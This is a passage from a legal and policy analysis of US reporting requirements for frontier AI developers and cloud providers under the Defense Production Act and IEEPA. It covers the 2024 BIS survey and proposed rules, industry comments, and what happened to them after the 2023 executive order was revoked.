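Representative Jay Obernolte's challenge to Raimondo shows that the dispute had reached Congress while the order was still in force. Critics of the DPA also have a broader complaint that has little to do with AI. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the Cato Institute, argues that administrations of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defence to turn a wartime statute into a general tool of economic intervention. That is a good argument for Congress to narrow the statute, but it is less useful to a company resisting a survey, because Congress itself widened the definition.

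### How well the objections hold up

The industry studies clause is the best answer to the claim that the DPA is only about production. A study does not require a shortage, since its purpose may be to find out whether a shortage exists. BIS had also run compulsory surveys for almost four decades, during which Congress repeatedly renewed the Act. This practice supports the use of a survey more than it supports the questions, which went well beyond the usual ones on finances and supply chains.

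The objection that there was no emergency is weaker. The DPA is not solely an emergency statute, and a passage Mehra quotes from it refers to meeting defence requirements during "peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". Unlike IEEPA, the statute behind the cloud proposal, section 705(a) contains no wording that makes the power to collect information depend on a declared emergency.

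Part of Mehra's evidence about Biden's purposes also comes from the wrong part of the order. She cites its language on ethical development, labelling of AI-generated content, discrimination and displaced workers. That language is in the opening sections, which set out Biden's general aims for AI policy. Section 4.2(a), which cites the DPA, asks companies about none of these subjects.

The survey was a modest use of power, which weakens an objection under the major questions doctrine. BIS questioned a few companies and did not restrict what they could release. Congress also explicitly allowed the government to demand information from "any person". The doctrine would be a more serious problem for a permanent reporting system, and more serious still if an agency used section 705 to decide which models companies could sell.

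Mehra's proposals narrow the disagreement further. She argues that a President could lawfully use the DPA for AI if his order had a concrete connection, or "nexus", to national defence, addressed specific threats and served tangible defence needs. She takes the nexus requirement from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), in which a federal appeals court reviewed an order President Bill Clinton had issued under a government procurement statute, not the DPA. She expects courts would defer to a President who required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities in order to guard against foreign adversaries. Her examples of lawful measures include requiring developers to evaluate and train their models to counter cyberattacks on defence networks. That requirement would be more intrusive than the survey, which required no testing.

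Mehra and BIS therefore differ more over the stated purpose than over the questions. BIS's account of weapons, sensors and hostile states comes much closer to her standard than the opening of the 2023 order does. But BIS published that account only in September 2024, so a company that sued over the survey could have argued that it was an after-the-fact explanation.

No court is known to have ruled on whether section 705 covers information about AI models, and Mehra discussed judicial review only as a possibility. The survey's legal basis was therefore disputed but intact when Trump took office. The statute's wording probably gave BIS the stronger case for most of its questions, and an arguable one for those about dangerous capabilities.

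### Whether Commerce could have sent the survey again the next day

BIS received its power to conduct surveys through the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13603* (2012), which distributes the President's DPA powers among agency heads. *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026), by the law firm Covington & Burling, describes the order as the government's "operating manual" for the Act. In section 104(d)(2), Obama told the Secretary of Commerce to work with the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security to analyse industries and assess their capability to support the national defence. In section 802(a), he delegated most of the President's title VII powers, including those in section 705, to agency heads for carrying out their work under the Act and the order.

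Trump did not revoke Executive Order 13603 on 20 January 2025, and the DPA was not due to expire until 30 September. BIS still had its survey regulations and, very probably, a valid control number. The Secretary of Commerce no longer had Biden's instruction to question AI developers, but section 104(d)(2) of Executive Order 13603 still instructed the Secretary to study industries that matter to national defence.

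Commerce could therefore have lawfully sent the same questionnaire on 21 January, subject to the same dispute about the statute's scope. The revocation removed the 2023 order's definition of a dual-use foundation model and its computing thresholds, but BIS needed neither, because it chooses whom to survey and could have described the models in its own words. The regulatory freeze of 20 January covered rules and guidance, and a questionnaire sent to named companies is not clearly either.

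A new survey that rested only on the DPA and Executive Order 13603 might even have been slightly easier to defend. Mehra used the 2023 order's broad social aims as evidence that its reporting requirements had little to do with national defence, and the new survey would not have been tied to those aims.

None of this made a second survey likely. BIS still had the legal power to send one, but its superiors showed no sign of wanting to use that power, and Trump could have stopped a survey by telling the Secretary of Commerce not to send it.

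Executive Order 13603 leaves some doubt about enforcement. In section 802(b)(2), Obama mentioned the subpoena power in connection with part II of the order (priority contracts), part III (loans and purchases) and section 702 (an annual report on side deals in defence exports), but not part I, which contains the instruction to study industries. A company could have argued that BIS had no power to issue a subpoena for such a study.

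BIS could have made two counterarguments. First, Obama wrote that the delegated powers "shall include" those on his list, which suggests the list is not complete. Second, Commerce also holds powers under part III, and BIS had said it needed the information partly to decide whether the government should stimulate the development of models. The doubt existed both before and after the revocation, and it affects only the use of subpoenas, not a company's duty to answer.

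Section 803(a) of Obama's order revoked a 1994 order on the same subject and stated that nothing in the new order affected "the validity or force of anything done under previous delegations". Trump's January 2025 revocation had no such clause, but the survey did not need one.

### The lapse of 2025 and the renewals since

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress periodically renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four exempt provisions: 50 U.S.C. 4514, 4557, 4558 and 4565. Section 705, at 50 U.S.C. 4555, is not among them, so BIS's power to compel answers ends if Congress lets the Act expire.

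The Act lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress had last renewed it in 2018 and missed the deadline during a debate about its scope, according to *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a note for government contractors by the law firm Haynes Boone. On 12 November, the House took up the bill that ended the lapse (Congressional Record, 2025). For about six weeks, an executive order delegated to Commerce a power that the President no longer held.

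Congress has since made three short extensions:

| Law | New expiry date |
|---|---|
| Public Law 119-37, November 2025 | 30 January 2026 |
| National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, December 2025 | 30 September 2026 |
| Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027, September 2026 | 11 December 2026 |

The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) describes the second extension. The most recent extension, set out in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), replaces the September date in the DPA's termination clause with 11 December. Trump signed the Act on 2 September, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*.

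The lapse had no known effect on the AI survey, which recipients had probably answered long before. If BIS had been relying on section 705 for continuing reports, companies could have argued that they had no duty to report during those six weeks, regardless of who was President or what his AI policy was.

The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688) would extend the DPA's expiry date by five years and change some of the DPA's provisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. At the end of October 2026, Congress still had to deal with the December deadline, government funding and several other expiring laws, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026).

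### The order of March 2026

Trump amended Executive Order 13603 on 13 March 2026 with an order titled "Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act". The text in the Federal Register amends only section 203, which deals with maximising domestic energy supplies. The Secretary of Commerce previously held that section's main powers alone, and now the Secretary of Energy can also exercise them independently.

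The amendment does not change section 802, which gives agency heads the title VII powers, or section 104(d)(2), on industry studies. Commerce's authority under section 705 is therefore unchanged.

Trump also clarified that his 2025 order on an energy emergency does not require agency heads to seek presidential action when they already hold the necessary power through Executive Order 13603 or another delegation. Although that order concerns energy, the same principle explains why Commerce could have surveyed AI developers without the 2023 order.

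### Later attempts to use the Act on AI companies

The government is not known to have used section 705 to question AI developers since the revocation. The one prominent threat to use the DPA against an AI company involved a different kind of demand.

In February 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was in a dispute with the Pentagon over contract terms that barred the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, which wanted terms that permitted all lawful uses, gave the company an ultimatum. The administration had proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic's cooperation, according to AI Central's *Power Moves*, a newsletter. The ultimatum prompted the Associated Press to publish an explanation of the Act, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026).

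Section 705 lets the government survey what a company makes, but not dictate the terms on which the company supplies it. For a demand of that kind, the Pentagon would presumably have needed title I, which covers priority contracts, and it would have faced a separate dispute over whether title I can override a supplier's restrictions on use.

The government turned to other powers. On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth said he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk to national security. In June, the Commerce Department reportedly placed export controls on two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and lifted them 18 days later. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, reports that in the lawsuits that followed, one court permanently blocked a key designation, while an appeals court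 upheld another.

These cases were not about section 705, but the DPA came up in one of them. According to AI Central, Judge Rita Lin pointed to a contradiction in the government's position in her August 2026 ruling for Anthropic. To use the DPA, the government would have had to treat the company as essential to national security, yet it had labelled the same company a threat. The administration's threat to invoke the Act is also hard to reconcile with the view that general-purpose AI models fall outside it. If the government can use the Act to obtain a model, it is difficult to argue that the Act does not let it ask how that model performs. This is an inference from the executive branch's position, and no court has endorsed it.

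Mandatory reporting is again under consideration. On 4 October 2026, Trump established a "Super Intelligence Force" to recommend how the government should oversee AI, and its head, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has said it is considering mandatory incident reporting by developers, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. It is not clear which statute would support such a duty. The task force has 120 days to report, until 1 February 2027. The DPA is due to expire more than seven weeks before that date, so Congress would have to renew it before Commerce could use section 705 to carry out the recommendations.

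## The September 2024 proposed reporting rule

In January 2024, BIS used its DPA power to survey selected developers. On 11 September 2024, it proposed a regulation under the same power. The proposed rule, published in the Federal Register, would have added section 702.7 to Part 702, BIS's survey regulations. It would have required companies to report every quarter, without being asked, if they were training very large models or acquiring very large computing clusters.

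BIS normally uses Part 702 to study one industry at a time. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* gives a recent survey of the semiconductor industry as an example. A standing duty to report for everyone above a threshold would have been new, and it would have been the first measure under section 4.2(a) aimed at companies in general. The AGORA database classifies the 2023 order as applying mainly to the government, but its *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) classifies the proposed rule as applying mainly to the private sector.

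### Who would have had to report

BIS proposed to cover every "U.S. person", meaning citizens, permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and any entity organised under American law, including its foreign branches. These entities included universities and research centres as well as businesses. The rule would not have covered a company organised abroad, even if it sold its model to American customers, but it would have covered that company's American subsidiary.

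A covered person would have had to notify BIS if it did either of the following, or planned to within six months:

- conduct a training run using more than 10^26 operations
- acquire, develop or come into possession of a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second for AI training, joined by networking faster than 300 gigabits per second

BIS also said that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, and that owners were to leave out any gain from "sparsity", a technique that raises a chip's nominal speed by skipping zeros. If each chip performs 10^15 operations per second, a cluster needs more than 100,000 chips to pass the threshold.

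The proposed rule would have raised the networking speed threshold in the cluster test from the 2023 order's 100 gigabits per second to 300. BIS also left out the order's condition that the machines be in a single data centre, so a cluster spread over several buildings might have counted. BIS did not explain either change. It asked for comments on the "updated" figures, but in the same passage described the thresholds as the ones in the 2023 order.

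The proposed rule's notification requirement covered more models than the order did. The order called for reports on dual-use foundation models, and BIS copied the order's definition of that term into the proposed rule, but the duty to notify applied to "any AI model training run" above the threshold. A developer training a weather model above the threshold would have had to notify BIS even if the model had no dangerous capabilities.

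### The quarterly cycle

The procedure had five steps:

1. The company emails BIS a notice by 15 April, 15 July, 15 October or 15 January, identifying the activities it plans in the following six months.
2. BIS replies with detailed questions, and the company has 30 calendar days to answer them.
3. If a notice or answer is incomplete, BIS returns it and the company has 14 days to correct it. BIS can repeat this step until the submission is complete.
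4. If BIS needs an answer clarified, the company has seven days to respond, but can ask for more time.
5. Once the company has nothing left to report, it confirms this every quarter for seven quarters. It can then stop until it has a new activity to report.

Developers would have done most of the work in the second step, when they answered BIS's questions. The questions had to cover training plans and security, the ownership and protection of model weights, red-team results, and other matters of safety or national security, but BIS could also ask about other topics. As with the January survey, developers would have had to report the results of any tests they ran, but would not have been required to run tests. BIS did not propose any power to stop or delay a training run.

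Some of the drafting was loose. BIS did not define what it means to "plan" a training run, which matters when a company is still weighing several options. It defined "knowledge" by reference to the export control regulations but never used the word in the section. BIS also counted the six months from the end of the quarter in its introduction, but from the notice, about two weeks later, in the regulation itself.

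BIS estimated that there would be zero to 15 new respondents and that their reports would take a combined 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that averages about 333 hours each, or 83 hours a quarter.

### What the commenters wanted

BIS accepted comments until 11 October 2024. The large trade associations did not ask BIS to drop the rule. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) wanted reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer questions. The Software & Information Industry Association also asked for reports once or twice a year in *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (SIIA, 2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted one report a year.

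All three associations thought BIS had underestimated the work. The Chamber pointed out that a company would need help from staff who run its computing infrastructure, build and test its models, forecast customers' demand for computing, and handle legal matters. This is plausible, particularly for plans six months ahead, but none of the associations offered its own estimate in hours. The Chamber also misread 333 hours as BIS's maximum for each company. It is the lowest average that BIS's numbers allow, because the same total split among five companies would average 1,000 hours each.

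SIIA added that quarterly reports might burden start-ups. This objection is less convincing, because a start-up that can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations can probably afford to report it.

The associations' best point was that the draft didn't make clear whether companies had to keep reporting clusters they had already reported. The 2023 order covered anyone who "possesses" a large cluster, but BIS's draft covered "coming into possession" of one, which happens only once. Under that wording, an owner who had reported a cluster and kept using it would have had nothing new to report. Yet BIS wrote in the draft's introduction that companies would keep filing for as long as they met the requirements. The Chamber asked BIS to clarify this, and CCIA proposed that the owner only have to confirm that the cluster was still running.

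CCIA also found the definition of "training" unclear. BIS defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). If a developer used 0.8 × 10^26 operations to build a model and 0.3 × 10^26 to fine-tune it, only the total would exceed the threshold, and BIS did not say whether to add the two stages. Both CCIA and SIIA recommended the counting principles of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that companies would at least measure computing the same way.

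Security was another common concern. CCIA and the Chamber wanted the reports to be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, and SIIA asked BIS to clarify whether they would be. CCIA and SIIA also objected to emailing such sensitive material. SIIA noted that encrypting an attachment and emailing the password separately gives little protection once an intruder can read the inbox. It suggested a secure portal like the one the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, uses for software suppliers.

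SIIA's comment also provides some evidence about the unpublished January survey. SIIA asked BIS to reconsider questions about performance benchmarks, "pauses" in development or deployment, and the role of outside evaluators. BIS had not mentioned any of these in the draft, so SIIA's members had probably encountered them in the survey.

Other commenters questioned the thresholds themselves. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar argued in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* that the thresholds might miss capable models and burden open-source projects. The first criticism is sound, because a developer that reached dangerous capabilities with fewer than 10^26 operations would not have had to notify BIS. The burden would fall only on very large open projects, but BIS did not exempt them, and its questions about how a developer protects its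 model weights make little sense when anyone can download the weights.

Groups concerned with the risks of AI wanted a stronger rule. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) worried that a quarterly schedule would miss sudden breakthroughs. Its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* proposed letting BIS request reports between the regular dates and giving employees and third parties a voluntary way to report. The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for* (Chaudhry 2024) also proposed a confidential channel for workers, along with more extensive quarterly reports and a chip registry to track large collections of hardware.

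These groups and the trade associations disagreed most about what BIS should do with the information. IAPS wanted BIS to pass safety-critical findings to other bodies, and perhaps to become a clearing house for them. The associations wanted as few people as possible to see the reports. The DPA's confidentiality rule was closer to what the associations wanted, since to share findings BIS would have needed either a national defence determination or a way to share them without disclosing company information.

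None of the three associations disputed BIS's power to issue the rule, although others were already challenging this use of the DPA. SIIA accepted that BIS had a role under both the order and the DPA. In its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the rule, urged Congress to authorise the reports explicitly.

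### A worked example

Suppose an American company owned a cluster with a theoretical maximum of exactly 10^20 operations per second. Chips do not reach their maximum speed during training, partly because they have to wait for data, so assume the cluster runs at 40 per cent of its maximum. It would then perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second and reach 10^26 operations after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

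This cluster would not itself have been reportable, because BIS set the threshold at "greater than" 10^20 operations per second. One more machine would have made it reportable, if the networking was fast enough. The training threshold used the same wording, so a run of exactly 10^26 operations would also have been exempt. A 30-day run on this cluster would have used about 1.04 × 10^26 operations, enough to require a notice.

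Now suppose that the company planned such a run for March 2025, and that BIS had issued the draft as a final rule in time for the January deadline. The company's obligations would have looked like this:

| Date | What the company would have owed under a final rule |
|---|---|
| 15 January 2025 | A notice of the March run and any other reportable activity planned up to 15 July |
| 20 January 2025 | No new duty, and no release from existing ones when Trump revoked the 2023 order |
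| 16 February 2025 | Answers to BIS's questions, if BIS had sent them on 17 January |
| 15 April 2025 | A notice covering the completed run and any plans up to 15 October |
| 15 July 2025 to 15 January 2027 | Seven quarterly confirmations that it had nothing to report, if it planned no more large runs |

Since BIS never issued a final rule, the company did not have to report anything under section 702.7 on any of these dates. It could have trained its model in March without telling BIS, unless BIS had separately sent it a survey.

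A final rule would have stayed in force after the revocation until BIS repealed it through a new rulemaking. Congress could also have overturned it under the Congressional Review Act, which gives a new Congress a simplified way to disapprove rules issued late in the previous administration.

BIS's AI Diffusion Rule, which covered the export of AI chips, is an example of how long a repeal can take. BIS issued the rule in January 2025 and announced in May that it would rescind it. According to *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, the front page of BIS's website, the agency formalised the rescission in another rule on 19 November 2026, about 18 months later. The comparison is imperfect because the Diffusion Rule was an export control, but it too remained in place after the administration had rejected it.

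The new leadership of BIS could have made the reporting rule much less demanding without repealing it. The proposed rule required a company to give detailed answers only if BIS sent it questions. If BIS had sent none, the company would only have had to send a short email every three months.

For the final rule to bind anyone by 15 January, BIS would normally have had to publish it at least 30 days earlier, by about 16 December 2024, which was 66 days after comments closed. If BIS had published the rule in late December or January, it might not yet have been in effect on inauguration day, and under the regulatory freeze, BIS would have been asked to consider postponing it.

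### Why BIS did not finish

BIS has not publicly explained why it did not finalize the rule. One likely reason is lack of time, since the comment period ended only 101 days before Trump's inauguration. In that time BIS would have had to answer the comments, settle how to measure computing, and decide what to do about clusters that companies had already reported. Because the proposed rule was a "significant regulatory action", the White House would also have had to review the final version before publication, and that review alone can take three months.

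Lack of time is probably not the whole explanation. BIS issued several other rules in January 2025, including the AI Diffusion Rule and new controls on biotechnology equipment. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a digest of Commerce's rulemaking plans by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, lists both. These were interim final rules, which an agency can issue before taking comments. BIS therefore had a faster procedure for its export controls, and it may also have considered them more urgent.

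After 20 January, BIS was no longer instructed to finish the reporting rule, and it could comply with both the regulatory freeze and the review order by taking no further action on the draft.

### What became of the draft

Eight months after the revocation, the proposed reporting rule was still on the Unified Agenda, the government's list of planned rules and the stage each has reached. In September 2025 the trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily reproduced BIS's entries from the spring 2025 edition in *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls*. The entries include the reporting rule, under its original title, at the "Final Rule Stage".

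An entry at that stage means that the agency's next formal step would be a final rule. It does not commit the agency to issuing one, and it creates no duty for companies. BIS had updated at least part of the list by then, since the AI Diffusion Rule appears in the same group under the heading "Rescinding", but it had not relabelled the reporting rule that way. BIS may have wanted to keep the option of issuing a final rule, or it may have carried over an old entry.

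There is no known 2026 agenda entry for the reporting rule, and no known notice withdrawing it. The Department of Commerce's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations* (2026), printed in the Federal Register on 14 August 2026, does not include the rule, but its absence does not show whether BIS has dropped it. The department prints only rules that are likely to have a significant effect on many small businesses or that are due for a periodic review, and publishes the complete agenda online. BIS certified in 2024 that the reporting rule would have no such effect on small businesses, so it would not be in the printed version even if BIS were still working on it.

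The law firm's digest of the 2026 agenda does not mention the rule either, even among the withdrawn ones. The withdrawn rules include several that were near the reporting rule on the 2025 list, such as proposed controls on brain-computer interfaces, so BIS had been removing old entries. However, the digest covers only rules that affect international trade. The firm's digest of the spring 2025 agenda, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*, also omitted the reporting rule, which was certainly on that agenda.

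The full online agenda would show whether BIS still lists the rule (identification number 0694-AJ55). Removing the entry would not by itself withdraw the proposal, and a proposed rule does not expire on a fixed date. The September 2024 draft is therefore still formally pending unless BIS has withdrawn it without attracting notice, though there is no sign of work on it. In late November 2026, the only AI rule BIS featured on its front page was the new export control on remote access to advanced chips.

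### Whether BIS could finish it without the 2023 order

The Bureau of Industry and Security cited the Defense Production Act, Executive Order 13603 of 2012 and Executive Order 14110 of 2023 as authority for the proposed rule. Only Executive Order 14110 has been revoked, and the Bureau wrote that its authority under the Act came from the 2012 order.

Section 702.7 would need little change. BIS wrote the thresholds, deadlines and definitions into the regulation itself. The section does not mention the 2023 order, but BIS would have to delete the order from the list of authorities. BIS planned to collect the reports under its existing approval for industry surveys, which also does not depend on the order.

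BIS would need to justify the rule more fully. In 2024 it told the public that section 4.2(a) dictated much of the information companies had to report. Now that the order has been revoked, BIS would have to defend each question as its own choice under the DPA. The estimate of zero to 15 companies is also out of date. BIS expected that number to rise as the technology advanced, unless it raised the thresholds.

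BIS would therefore be wise to ask for comments again before issuing a final rule. Commenters in 2024 were responding to a proposal that the President had ordered, and some might have objected more strongly if BIS had proposed it by choice. A company that sued could argue that it never had a fair chance to comment on the new reasoning. It could also argue that section 705 does not support permanent reporting by AI developers, which BIS would find harder to defend than a single survey.

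BIS would also need Congress to renew the DPA, whose current extension ends on 11 December 2026.

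## The January 2024 proposed rule for cloud providers

*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) would have required cloud companies to report on their foreign customers. BIS filed the proposed rule with the Federal Register on 26 January 2024, the same day it sent the survey to AI developers, and the Register published it on 29 January. BIS proposed that American developers report on themselves eight months later, in September.

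BIS's proposed rule applied to providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), companies that rent out basic computing, storage or networking on which customers run their own software. It included American companies that resell another provider's service. It excluded the foreign subsidiaries of American providers, as commenters had asked.

Only one of the proposed rule's eleven sections dealt mainly with AI training. Most of the others set out identity checks on foreign customers, a project Trump had started in his first term.

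### Trump's order of 2021 and Biden's additions

Trump signed *Executive Order 13984* (Federal Register, 2021) on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office. He wrote that foreign hackers rent American servers and move elsewhere before investigators can obtain records through legal process. The order, which does not mention AI, gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to propose rules requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers (section 1) and rules letting the Secretary restrict accounts linked to particular countries or persons (section 2).

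Commerce missed the July 2021 deadline. It asked for public comment that September and received 21 responses, but had still not proposed a rule when Biden signed the 2023 order. That order added reports on AI training, in section 4.2(c), and identity checks by foreign resellers, in section 4.2(d). BIS put the earlier requirements and these additions into a single proposed rule.

### Identity checks and resellers

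Each provider would have had to write and follow a customer identification program, with these steps:

1. Collect every prospective customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses.
2. Decide whether the customer and its beneficial owners are American. A beneficial owner is an individual who owns at least 25 per cent of the customer or exercises substantial control over it.
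3. Verify the identity of any foreign customer or owner, using documents or other methods, well enough to form a "reasonable belief" about who they are.
4. Refuse, restrict, monitor or close the account if verification fails.
5. Keep the records for two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it.

Providers would have had to certify their programs to Commerce every year and provide a written copy within ten days of a request. Trump's 2021 order had listed national identification numbers, but BIS left them out of the first step because it accepted that checking them would be unduly burdensome.

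A provider could have applied for an exemption by running an approved program to detect and stop abuse of its services. The exemption would have covered the identity program but not the reports on AI training.

Foreign resellers are harder for an American agency to regulate, so BIS proposed placing the duty on the providers that supply them. A provider would have had to deal only with resellers whose identity programs met the same standard, and to certify those programs too. If a provider learned that a reseller's program was failing and the reseller did not fix the problem, the provider would have had to end the relationship within 30 days.

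### Reports on AI training

The proposed rule would have required providers to report any transaction by or for a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. The capabilities BIS listed included finding software vulnerabilities, automating attacks on networks and generating disinformation.

BIS's examples went beyond ordinary rental. An American company that invested in a foreign developer, and paid partly in computing credits, would have had to report if it had reason to believe the developer would use them to train such a model. An American company that trained the model itself for a foreign client would also have had to report. A training run could also have become reportable partway through, if new results showed that the model would be more capable than planned.

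In its introduction, BIS described the reports as covering the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. The draft regulation asked for much more, including:

- the estimated number of operations and the start and end dates
- training practices, including the type of chip
- how the customer stores and protects the model weights
- any security incident in the past four years that had exposed the weights or source code

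The proposed rule did not include a computing threshold. Section 4.2(c) of the order contained an interim test that combined the order's 10^26 training threshold with its threshold for computing clusters, but BIS left both figures out. BIS planned to publish the technical conditions later in interpretive rules and update them as the technology changed.

### Special measures and penalties

The special measures would have let the Secretary forbid certain accounts or set conditions on them. The Secretary could have applied a measure to anyone in a foreign country where a significant number of people offer or obtain American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or to one foreign person with a pattern of doing so. BIS did not name any country or person.

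Before imposing a measure, the Secretary would have had to consult other departments and consider the cost to American providers. The measure would have lapsed after 365 days unless the Secretary extended it. BIS was unclear about when a measure would start. It wrote in the introduction that a determination would take effect 30 days after publication, but under one paragraph of the draft regulation the measure would begin immediately, and under another providers would have 180 days before they had to comply.

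Trump had not mentioned penalties in the 2021 order, so BIS proposed using those in IEEPA. The maximum civil penalty was the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. A wilful violation could bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. These penalties would have been far heavier than those for ignoring the survey of AI developers.

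### The objections

Comments closed on 29 April 2024. Industry groups were more hostile to this draft than to the September one. In comments for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Voci (2024) urged the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order itself. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024) asked the Commerce Department to withdraw the proposal. Its members include cloud providers, data centres and domain registries, most of them small or medium-sized.

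An agency normally answers comments when it issues the final rule, and BIS had not issued one by the time Trump took office. The closest BIS came to a reply was in the January 2024 proposed rule, where it responded to comments from 2021, which had raised some of the same points.

Both groups argued that identity checks would not stop serious attackers, who give false names or take over the accounts of real Americans. They cited a September 2023 report by a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security, which concluded that the checks in the 2021 order were unlikely to reduce abuse. The committee was assessing the order as Trump wrote it, which included national identification numbers. BIS later dropped those numbers, making the checks cheaper but not addressing the use of false names. BIS had heard this objection in 2021 and went ahead anyway. One of its aims was to give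 investigators records to request after an attack, and a provider's records of payment details and IP addresses could help them even if the customer's name was false.

The i2Coalition also argued that the rule would reach almost everyone who uses the internet. BIS defined an IaaS product partly by whether customers can run software that is "not predefined", a phrase it did not explain. BIS also suggested that the definition covered services such as proxy servers and content delivery networks, which hold copies of web pages close to their readers. The coalition expected providers to verify Americans too, because a provider can't tell who is foreign without checking. BIS's introduction to the proposed rule partly supports this, because providers would have been required to collect the same basic information from all prospective customers but to verify only the foreign ones.

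The dispute over cost is harder to judge. BIS estimated that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition contrasted this with a survey in which banks put the cost of their own customer reviews at $500 to $4,500. Banks are a doubtful comparison because they follow detailed international rules against money laundering. Voci told the government not to compare the two industries, since cloud companies have no such common standards. BIS had conceded that some providers would face compliance costs, and it offered flexible programs and exemptions in response.

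Voci warned that European regulators would see the checks as a new route for American surveillance, which could push customers towards European cloud companies. BIS had already told the 2021 commenters that it had tried to keep the rules consistent with foreign data protection law, so that either the law would not protect the information or an exemption would apply. BIS did not examine any particular country's law in that reply.

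The AI reports drew separate complaints. According to Voci, a provider can normally see only how much computing a customer uses, on what chips and for how long, so it could not describe the customer's training methods or security. This argument is convincing about the contents of a report but less so about when one would be due. A provider would have had to report only if it had "knowledge" of the training, which BIS defined to include awareness of a high probability.

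Voci proposed limiting the reports to customers in countries of concern who use a set amount of computing, such as 10^26 operations, on export-controlled chips within about three months. The time limit would exclude ordinary long-term customers, but it would also be easy to avoid. A cluster of 25,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and running at 40 per cent of that speed, needs about 116 days to perform 10^26 operations, so a developer using it would never have appeared in a report.

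The proposal also faced legal objections. Voci asked how the reports could be reconciled with the Stored Communications Act, which generally bars providers from disclosing customer records without legal process or the customer's consent. Providers could have required consent in their contracts. IEEPA also protects people from liability for acting in good faith under its regulations. That would help a provider sued by a customer, but it does not settle whether BIS could demand the records.

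The i2Coalition doubted that IEEPA lets Commerce regulate either dealings entirely between Americans or the transmission of information. The first objection has some merit against identity checks that also cover American customers, but little against the AI reports, which concerned only foreign persons. As for the second, IEEPA does exclude personal communications that transfer nothing of value, but renting thousands of chips for money is a different kind of activity.

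The coalition had a stronger argument about the missing threshold. The APA lets agencies issue interpretive rules without notice and comment because such rules are supposed to explain existing duties, not create new ones. BIS called its future technical conditions "binding", and they would have determined which transactions a provider had to report. A court might well have required BIS to seek public comment on them first.

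### Which powers ended with the 2023 order

Voci had also asked Commerce to split the draft into two rules, one for each executive order. BIS had not done this by January 2025, so Trump's revocation removed the basis for only part of the draft.

| Part of the draft | Instruction to propose it | Grant of IEEPA powers | After 20 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks by American providers | 2021 order, section 1 | 2021 order, section 7(a) | Commerce kept the power |
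| Special measures | 2021 order, section 2 | 2021 order, section 7(a) | Commerce kept the power |
| Identity checks by foreign resellers | 2023 order, section 4.2(d) | 2023 order, section 4.2(e) | Grant ended; the 2021 order might still be enough |
| Reports on AI training | 2023 order, section 4.2(c) | 2023 order, section 4.2(e) | Grant ended; the 2021 order is a doubtful substitute |

The grant of IEEPA authority in section 4.2(e) ended with the 2023 order, unlike the DPA delegation behind the survey. But Trump had made a similar grant in section 7(a) of the 2021 order, for the purposes of that order, and he left it in place.

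BIS could therefore have argued that section 7(a) covered the whole proposed rule. The argument is fairly strong for resellers. Under Trump's 2021 order, the rules should cover any foreign "lessee or sub-lessee", and a reseller's customer is a kind of sub-lessee.

The argument is weaker for the AI reports. Trump wanted to deter foreign hackers from using American cloud services, and a report on a model that could automate attacks is somewhat related to that aim. But he described an authority to require record-keeping, which is different from making a company report its customers to the government unasked. Biden also included a new grant of authority in section 4.2(e), which suggests that his lawyers did not want to rely on the old one. BIS did list the 2021 order, and not the 2023 order, in the draft's formal citation of authority, but this helps BIS only slightly because a citation cannot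 extend a power that the President has not delegated.

Trump's 2021 order told the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations, and BIS did so in January 2024. A year later, Commerce still had the power to issue final identity rules but had no deadline for doing so.

### A foreign training run in January 2025

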